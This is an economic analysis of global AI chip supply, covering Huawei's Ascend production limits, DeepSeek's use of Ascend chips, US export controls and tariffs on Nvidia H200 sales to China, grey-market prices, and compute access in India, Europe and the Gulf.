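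The smuggling figures are speculative. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei, and Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

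IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reported an earlier plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. Huawei now expects to ship about 1.5 million chips, half of them 950PRs that don't need HBM.

SMIC could supply the dies for many more chips. SemiAnalysis thinks the Ascend line needs at most 20,000 wafers a month, out of SMIC's 45,000 or more for advanced chips. At the 35% yield in the table above, 20,000 wafers would provide the logic dies for 500,000 chips a month, four times Huawei's estimated output in 2026.

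CXMT's HBM capacity is expected to grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. But in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, partly because CXMT's yields are lower. Epoch AI expects that gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028.

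The Council on Foreign Relations is equally pessimistic about 2027, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. This claim makes sense only if it counts just the chips with Chinese HBM, for which Epoch AI puts the gap in 2026 at nearly 200 to one. If we count all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's output that year.

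Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will need even more memory. It is due in the first quarter of 2027 and has 288 GB of HBM, which it reads at 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). It will read memory 2.4 times as fast as the 950DT, but each chip will use as much HBM as two 950DTs with 144 GB each.

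Smuggling can't make up the difference either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, or more than $160 billion at $60.

China's position could be much better by 2030. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be up to 20 times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

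### What cheap power can make up for

China has enough data-centre capacity for its chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts there, compared with 56 in the United States. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would need only 2 or 3 gigawatts.

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China for AI. Epoch AI estimated how much power its buildings could use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the total at about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world by this measure. Horinger's total could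 be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

The chips at Horinger are also less efficient. They draw 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Horinger provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Colossus 2 provides about 1,200. Horinger therefore needs 2.5 times as much electricity for the same peak computation. If an American site pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, Horinger would have to pay 3.3 cents to spend the same on electricity per unit of work.

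Even free power wouldn't make Huawei's chips cheaper to use than Nvidia's. With the chip's price spread over its life as before, a petaFLOPS costs about $2,900 a year on a 950PR and $1,900 on a B200. Electricity for the B200 adds less than $300 a year per petaFLOPS. A Chinese owner of 950PRs who got free power would still pay about $700 a year more per petaFLOPS than a B200 owner, not counting the extra servers and buildings that weaker chips need.

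### DeepSeek's Ascend chips

Peak speeds don't show how well a chip works in practice, and Huawei's software has long been a weakness. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Running a finished model is easier than training one. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. Half of all users received the first token of their answer within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user.

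These are good speeds for a live service, but they are weak evidence about cost. DeepSeek had stored earlier results for 97.2% of the input, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. DeepSeek published no comparable figures for an Nvidia system.

DeepSeek published estimated revenue of about 118 yuan ($17.60) per card per hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a card that cost 250,000 yuan ($37,000) would earn back its price in about three months. The real payback time would be longer, because the estimate seems to assume the card runs at full load, and the card also needs servers, power and a building. Still, the estimate helps explain why a company would pay that much for a chip with half the computing speed of an H100.

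DeepSeek has also published the code, so other companies can use its improvements. That should reduce the software problem for running models. There is less evidence for training, although the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they could get them, and to accept higher costs when they couldn't.

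### Who pays for the more expensive chips

Chinese AI companies bear most of the cost. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). That is half the 950DTs Huawei is expected to make in 2026. At the quoted price, they would cost $6 billion. Enough B200s to match their total memory bandwidth would cost $2.8 billion, and enough to match their total 8-bit computing speed would cost $1.2 billion.

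Part of the extra money goes to grey-market memory dealers and part to Huawei. If each chip cost $13,300 to make, Huawei would earn a gross profit of $3.8 billion on the order.

Government pressure to buy Chinese chips makes compute more expensive. Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware, and is pushing Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80% of domestic demand. While memory is scarce, such a rule raises the price of Chinese chips more than the supply, and mostly changes who gets them. For example, Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chipmaker, has doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, partly by giving up chips it had set aside for its own use.

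In the longer run, guaranteed customers make it safer for Chinese companies to invest in new factories. They also give programmers a reason to improve Huawei's software.

Taxpayers bear some of the cost through electricity discounts and support for chip factories. If a local government halved an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for DeepSeek's new site, the discount would be worth about $80 million a year, assuming the chips use as much power as Epoch AI expects the 950DTs planned for Horinger to use. The discount would total $400 million over five years, far less than the $3.2 billion or more that DeepSeek would pay above the price of equivalent B200s.

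Subsidies for chip factories could do more, especially if the factories make memory. Even if SMIC gave its wafers away, a 950DT would cost only about $840 less to produce. If CXMT could supply all of the chip's memory at $15 per gigabyte, Huawei would save about $8,100 per chip compared with the assumed grey-market price, and it could make more chips.

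## How do export controls change what buyers pay and can get?

At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Elsewhere the same server should cost about $315,000, counting $30,000 for each chip and $75,000 for the rest of the server. US export controls are part of the reason for the difference, but by then Washington had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of these chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing was keeping most of them out.

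### Who gets the extra money

An export limit creates a shortage in the country it targets. Suppose Chinese buyers want 100 − P units of a product at a price of P, and the price everywhere else is 40. Without a limit, they buy 60 units. If the United States lets only 20 units through, the price in China rises to 80, because that is the price at which buyers want 20. Each unit is then worth 40 more in China than elsewhere, and who gets that 40 depends on how the sale is arranged.

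| Arrangement | Who gets the extra 40 per unit |
|---|---|
| The seller charges Chinese buyers 80 | The seller |
| The seller charges 40 everywhere, and licences name the buyers | The Chinese companies with licences |
| Middlemen buy at 40 abroad and resell in China | The middlemen, minus their costs |
| The US government charges 40 per unit | The US government |

In every case, the extra comes to 800 for the 20 units. Chinese buyers also go without the other 40 units, which they valued at 40 to 80 each. They lose another 800 in value as a result, and nobody receives it.

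Under a complete ban, there are no legal imports to profit from. The profit goes instead to middlemen and to domestic companies such as Huawei, which can charge more because their customers can't buy anything better.

Buyers outside China gain a little. While parts are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to someone else. If this added 10% to the supply elsewhere, the earlier estimates suggest a $35,000 chip would cost $800 to $1,600 less.

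### What a 15% or 25% charge costs Nvidia

A government can also allow the sales and take a share of the revenue. The United States has asked for 15% on Nvidia's H20 chip and 25% on its H200. An H200 costs about $3,480 to make, so Nvidia could pay either rate and still make a large profit.

| Per H200 | No charge | 15% charge | 25% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
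| Paid to the government | $0 | $4,500 | $7,500 |
| Production cost | $3,480 | $3,480 | $3,480 |
| Left for Nvidia | $26,520 | $22,020 | $19,020 |
| Share of the price left | 88% | 73% | 63% |

If the charge is a share t of the price P, and the chip costs c to make, Nvidia makes money on the sale as long as:

(1 − t) × P > c

A seller still makes money after paying the charge if the charge is smaller than its gross margin, which is 88% here. A server maker with Supermicro's 9% margin would lose money at either rate.

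How much of the charge Nvidia would absorb depends partly on whether licences limit the number of chips it can sell. If they do, and Nvidia already charges as much as Chinese buyers will pay, it has to bear the whole charge. If it can sell as many as it likes, the charge has the same effect on the price as raising the production cost from c to c / (1 − t), where t is the charge as a share of the sale price. At 25%, that is equivalent to raising the cost from $3,480 to $4,640. With linear demand, buyers pay half of that increase, or $580 more. With constant elasticity, the price is a fixed multiple of cost, so it rises by a third, from $30,000 to $40,000.

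Nvidia also has to consider what else it could make with the parts. Memory is the scarcest, and an H200 has 141 GB of the same HBM3E that goes into a B200.

| Chip | Gross profit per chip | Gross profit per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|
| H200 sold to China, no charge | $26,520 | $188 |
| H200 sold to China, 15% charge | $22,020 | $156 |
| H200 sold to China, 25% charge | $19,020 | $135 |
| B200 sold elsewhere | $28,600 | $149 |

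At 25%, Nvidia would do slightly better by putting the memory into B200s for other customers, unless Chinese buyers paid at least $32,700 for an H200. Judging by the unofficial market, they would pay far more.

### From a ban to paid licences

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024, it added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

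In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with rules that varied by group of countries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration was getting stricter with China. In April 2025 it required a licence even for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to stay within the limits, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). In August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, so 15% would have brought the government about $7.5 million. Nvidia blamed politics and stronger Chinese competitors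 for the low sales.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect a month later. BIS now considers applications case by case, rather than presuming that it will refuse, for chips with less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bits per operation, which is essentially Epoch AI's measure of performance. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, while a B200, at about 36,000, is far over the limit.

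Applicants must also give assurances about security and supply to US customers, pay for independent testing and keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

The 25% charge is an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. An importer pays a tariff on the declared value of the goods, so the bill could be less than 25% of the final price.

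### What Nvidia sold

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked for permission to send more than 3.4 million chips to China. The Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

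These are approvals, not deliveries. The House committee that released the records marked them "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out. Nvidia's sales were much smaller:

| Nvidia's quarter | Licensed data-centre chips sold to China | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| To October 2025 | About $50 million | 0.1% |
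| To July 2026 | Less than $890 million | Less than 1% |
| To October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |
| To January 2027 (forecast) | None | None |

The July figure comes from 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), which also reports that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion there, which made up almost a third of the amount by which it beat its forecast.

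In November, Kress said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. She had just become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, and didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

### What Beijing let in

A Chinese company can get an H200 only if Washington permits the export and Beijing permits the import, so the stricter government limits how many arrive. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and that Beijing wanted companies to train models on them but run finished models on Chinese chips where possible. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

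Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Together, they would provide about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026.

That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its licensed sales to China in the two quarters to October cover at most 110,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia may still own many of the chips in Hong Kong, or other companies may have bought them for resale. The two sources may also be wrong.

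Chinese companies have turned to products that need no such approval. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker graphics card that complies with US rules. The order's combined list price is more than $35 billion, or about $11,700 per card, and the total is more than ten times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales. If Nvidia delivers the cards, Chinese companies will get a great deal of computing power, though spread across weaker cards that are less convenient to use.

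### The tariff on chips for American data centres

The tariff on chips bound for China doesn't apply to most AI hardware that stays in the United States, because it covers only a narrow group of advanced chips and exempts those for US data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. A 25% tariff on all of them would have cost importers $36 billion.

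A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government still hadn't published it in late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad chip tariff is coming but that companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States will be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

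Without the exemption, the tariff on a $35,000 B200 would be $8,750. If the buyer paid all of it, the yearly cost of owning the chip would rise by $2,100, or 12%. By comparison, free electricity would lower the yearly cost by only 7%. Nvidia could afford to pay the tariff itself, but it has little reason to while it can sell the same chips tariff-free to customers in other countries.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

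Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a B200 could rent one in another country. Singapore-based Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. Beijing had told companies to keep their Nvidia hardware overseas.

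BIS closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also treats a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

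| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred GB300s fill less than three racks. Renting 333 B200s for a year would cost about $19 million at $6.62 an hour each, so a start-up could still rent enough to run a modest service. The 10,000 H200s that a large Chinese internet company received would be 13 times the limit.

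Operators can't get around the limit by spreading customers over several sites, because BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, if the operator meets reporting and other conditions.

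The rule makes three other changes:

- Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the final user has its headquarters in the United States. Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.
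- Chinese chip designers will find it harder to have their chips made at foundries such as TSMC.
- BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the trained parameters of AI models. This changes little for buyers, since nobody was enforcing it, but it ends 18 months of doubt about which parts still applied.

BIS normally drafts such rules, but BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. Chris McGuire, a former US official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". If he is right, the department now has to decide on licence applications under a rule it didn't want.

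### Early effects on cloud contracts

The rule has had little visible effect on existing contracts so far. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so they don't have to stop serving them before 17 February 2027. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster advises them to focus on the 12 million limit and how BIS adds up linked sites. It also suggests that operators consider separating the hardware that serves Chinese customers from the rest, though this would make it harder to move work between sites.

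Some capacity has already returned to the rental market, though the main price indexes barely moved. One neocloud executive thought a gigawatt might come back, enough to hold about 480,000 B200s, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. If Chinese companies had been renting most of that gigawatt, they would lose more computing power under the rule than Huawei will make in 2026. Whether they were is very uncertain, because nobody has published how much they rent abroad.

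Further restrictions may follow. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that the administration would keep data centres from being built abroad because China would end up with them. Trump promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and hadn't yet told officials about the plan.

### Prices and volumes on the unofficial market

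The few known prices in China are mostly quotes rather than confirmed sales, but they show large premiums.

| Product | Price in China | Estimated price elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 card, in a university's procurement result | $65,000 | $30,000 | 2.2 |
| Server with eight H200s | $900,000 | $315,000 | 2.8 |
| Blackwell server, if it has eight chips | $3 million | $355,000 to $470,000 | 6 to 8 |

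The premium is largest for Blackwell, which no Chinese company can legally import. Outside China, $3 million is almost enough to buy a rack with 72 of these chips.

The H200 premium is probably somewhat overstated, because the prices for other countries date from 2025 and rents for older chips have risen everywhere since. If an H200 server outside China now costs 40% more than it did then, in line with the rise in H100 contract rents up to the spring of 2026, the ratio falls from 2.8 to 2.

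In China, Nvidia and Huawei chips also cost about the same for a given computing speed. At the university's price, an H200 costs about $33,000 per petaFLOPS of 8-bit computing speed, compared with $37,300 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Huawei seems to charge roughly what its customers would otherwise pay on the unofficial market.

A year earlier, when the United States still banned its export, the H200 server had cost about a third as much in China, or $300,000, close to the estimated price elsewhere. The price therefore tripled while the United States was relaxing its policy. US controls can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese demand for compute grew quickly over the same year and Beijing was limiting imports.

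The premium is also a clue to how many diverted chips reach China. If middlemen could bring in as many as they liked, they would compete until the price there was only slightly higher than elsewhere. The gap was small in October 2025 and large a year later, which suggests that diverted chips were plentiful relative to demand at first but not later.

There is little direct evidence of how many chips reach China through unofficial channels. Reuters' sources said "small quantities" of H200s did so in 2026 but gave no number. Much larger volumes may have passed through Megaspeed, whose deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion. Johnson writes that some of these chips may have gone to China. At $44,400 per GPU, the lower estimate for a GB200 rack, $12 billion would buy about 270,000 GPUs. That is an upper limit on how many Megaspeed could have diverted, not an estimate of how many it did,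 because it openly used many of its chips in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion in 2024, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department hasn't accused it of wrongdoing.

### Do the controls work?

Supporters argue that the controls deprive Chinese developers of compute at little cost to American companies. The cost does seem small for now. Nvidia has given up a market that brought in 2% of its revenue, but it can't make enough chips for its other customers, and it expects its total revenue to rise next quarter.

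Huang put the potential Chinese market at $50 billion a year, which would yield $37.5 billion in gross profit at a 75% gross margin. While memory is scarce, Nvidia could supply China only by diverting chips from other customers, so it loses a small part of that profit to export controls. It will lose most of it once supply catches up.

If all 879,000 approved chips had arrived in China, they would have provided about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Chinese buyers don't have enough compute, or they wouldn't pay six times the normal price for Blackwell chips.

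Critics of export controls can point to how closely China trails America in AI. In November, a group of senators cited estimates that China's best AI is only six to nine months behind America's, even though China's leading chipmaker produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But the controls had a large gap when these estimates were made, because Chinese companies could still legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. The estimates therefore don't show how far behind Chinese developers would be without rented chips.

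The main argument against the controls is that they give Huawei a protected market and fund its learning. Huang made a version of this argument when lobbying Trump, saying that American companies could hold back their Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. A price comparison supports the claim that the controls protect Huawei's market. An H200 has twice the 8-bit computing speed of a 950DT and 20% more memory bandwidth. If Nvidia could sell it freely in China for $30,000, Huawei could charge only $15,000 to $25,000 for a 950DT, depending on whether the customer cared about computing speed or memory bandwidth. Huawei's gross profit per chip would fall from about $24,000 to between $1,700 and $11,700.

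Washington let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in 2026, but Beijing kept most of them out. That is strong evidence that Huawei would have a protected market even without US controls. Critics reply that Beijing is cautious because Washington keeps changing the rules. A Chinese company that had planned around the H20 in early 2025, or around rented Blackwells in 2026, would have lost its supply within months. The critics are probably partly right, but China was subsidising its own chip industry long before the US controls began in 2022. Beijing might also treat Blackwell chips differently from the H200, but nobody can tell while the United States bans them.

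The second part of the argument, that profits help Huawei catch up, depends on what it can buy with them. At present, Huawei is short of memory more than money. The US ban on selling chips makes Huawei richer, but the restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines stop it from turning its profits into many more chips, at least until Chinese memory makers expand. The United States could drop the ban on chips and keep the restrictions on equipment, but Chinese developers would then get far more compute right away.

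At $30,000 each, $50 billion a year would buy about 1.7 million H200s, with nearly twice the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 7 to 11 times as much computing power as those H200s provide. People who expect the next two or three years of AI development to matter most have good reason to support the export ban, even if it makes Huawei stronger by 2030. What Huawei does with its profits is a bigger worry for anyone who expects a longer contest.

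## What decides access for countries outside the United States and China?

Of the AI compute delivered since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, and this share may be shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, so if China still received 10%, everyone else received 12%.

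AI hardware costs about the same worldwide (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*), so higher chip prices abroad can't explain why access differs between countries. Interest rates, waiting times and US licensing rules vary much more.

### Location, owner and supplier

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three senses in which compute can belong to a country: the chips are on its territory, its companies own the data centres, or its companies supply the chips. A Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt with Nvidia GPUs is German in the first sense and American in the other two.

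Epoch AI's country shares measure where chips are located. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can track them from there through customs records, and it adds the chips that China makes itself. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker. The method is less reliable for chips that are shipped onward after the first delivery. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

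Lists of known data centres are less complete. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI sites had about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026, and that three of those sites were in China. Chinese totals in such lists are probably too low, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds.

Hawkins and colleagues instead looked at nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. They found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of those countries had chips suited to training models. The count covers what outside customers can rent but leaves out private clusters and national supercomputers. It also treats a region with a few hundred chips the same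 as one with 100,000.

Compute is distributed even more unevenly by owner. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has about a quarter. They also own a lot of compute outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects in other countries and found that US companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment. American and Chinese companies supply almost all the chips.

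Other parts of the supply chain show the same split between location and ownership. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which is in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, but Vietnamese companies hold only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither location nor ownership is enough to give a government control.

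### The same cluster at 6% and 15% interest

Suppose two companies each build a cluster of 1,000 B200s. At the earlier figures for a large US data centre, each pays $53,800 per GPU for hardware and $25,100 per GPU for the building, or $78.9 million in all. They spread the hardware cost over five and a half years and the building cost over 14. Both borrow in dollars, one at 6% interest and the other at 15%.

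| Interest rate and chip price | Cost per year | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, full price | $16.2 million | $1.85 |
| 15%, full price | $21.1 million | $2.41 |
| 15%, chips 30% cheaper | $18.2 million | $2.08 |
| 15%, chips 50% cheaper | $16.2 million | $1.85 |
| 6%, chips 50% cheaper | $12.3 million | $1.41 |

The company that borrows at 15% pays $5 million a year more and would need a 50% discount on its chips to make up the difference. A 30% discount, about what OpenAI is thought to have received, would cover only three fifths of it.

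A 15% loan in a local currency may be less of a burden than it looks. If prices in the country are rising quickly, the company can usually charge its customers more each year, while its repayments stay the same. A dollar loan has a lower rate but adds exchange-rate risk. If the company earns local currency and that currency loses 20% of its value against the dollar, every repayment costs 25% more in local currency, and so does the next order of chips.

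Phillips-Robins and colleagues leave borrowing costs out of their comparison of ten countries because they assume that a hyperscaler pays for the site with its own cash. Their results therefore describe what a hyperscaler such as Amazon or Google would earn in each country. A local company that has to borrow could earn much less in the same place.

### Delays, duties and small orders

The other obstacles to buying chips mostly cost less than expensive credit. These are the extra yearly costs per GPU for the company that borrows at 6% and would otherwise pay $16,200:

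| Obstacle | Extra cost per GPU per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Interest at 15% | $5,000 | 31% |
| Import duty of 15% on the rack | $1,500 | 9% |
| Electricity at twice the price | $1,200 | 7% |
| Paying 9% more for the rack, as a neocloud might | $900 | 5% |

Order size matters most to universities and start-ups. A server with eight Blackwell chips is easier to afford than a $3.2 million rack, but its chips can't work together as closely as the 72 in a rack.

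Access can also depend on how long a buyer commits. An Indian investor quoted in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) said that companies have a better chance of getting capacity if they commit to three years, but that start-ups find it hard to forecast their demand. Many of these start-ups get free cloud credits in their first year but still can't get enough compute. The payments company Juspay had money to spend on GPUs but was told to wait three to six months. The founder of a robotics company said a whole team can wait three or four months for one card.

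Power causes longer delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre over 12 years and estimated that opening a year late would cost an American owner $543 million, or about 5.5% of the site's value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and moderate tariffs on servers $172 million. The site would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity, but a year's delay would cost much less than a year of revenue at that rate because the owner still earns most of the revenue later. The chips also usually arrive near the end of construction, so they don't sit idle for the whole year.

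Bringing a data centre into operation takes an estimated 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, and Germany is the slowest of the ten countries compared. India ranks fifth as a place to build, but it would rise to second if it could cut a year from its timeline. These estimates are uncertain because projects within a country vary a lot and companies keep much of the relevant data private.

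### India, Europe and the Gulf

To try to get around these obstacles, India subsidises time on shared GPUs, the European Union is helping to fund public computing centres, and the Gulf states are buying large numbers of chips through companies they back.

| | India | European Union | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $1.2 billion for the whole AI programme, over 40% of it for compute | €20 billion planned for gigafactories | Mostly investment by state-backed companies |
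| Chips | More than 38,000 | About 100,000 planned per gigafactory | Up to 35,000 GB300s licensed to each of two companies in November 2025 |
| Price to users | About $0.72 an hour | Free to eligible small companies at AI factories | Commercial rates |

India's government subsidizes GPU time through the IndiaAI Mission rather than buying the chips itself. Companies bid to supply the time, and the government pays part of the bill for approved start-ups and researchers. After three rounds, the average winning bid was 115 rupees ($1.28) an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay about 65 rupees ($0.72), according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). Both conversions use a rate of 90 rupees to the dollar.

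The winning bid for an H100 in India was about $1.56 an hour, while neocloud customers elsewhere were paying $2.74. Suppliers would earn about 75% more by renting their H100s at the higher price, and they have asked to sell to customers abroad. Officials are likely to encourage this because they say there isn't enough demand in India.

By August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for only about ten days. The count may leave out larger allocations to the 20 government-backed AI models, but it fits the complaint about low demand.

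Companies like Juspay wait months for GPUs even though India has some to spare. The subsidised pool is for approved applicants, and Juspay wants its own hardware. Suppliers may also have promised some of the 38,000 GPUs without yet providing them.

In the latest round, the government plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 more GPUs in advance. At the average price so far, that would cost 50 billion rupees, about half the programme's whole budget. If users took every hour at 65 rupees, the government would recover 57% of that cost, but taxpayers would bear the full cost of any hours left unused. The government also expects a 1–2% stake in the start-up Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

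Sahdev objects that India is subsidising computation, the one thing that is getting cheaper by itself, and should spend more on data in Indian languages. Computation has become much cheaper for companies that buy each new generation of chips. But the price of renting chips rose during 2026, so the subsidy was worth more to Indian users than in an ordinary year, and Sahdev's argument will be stronger once the shortage ends.

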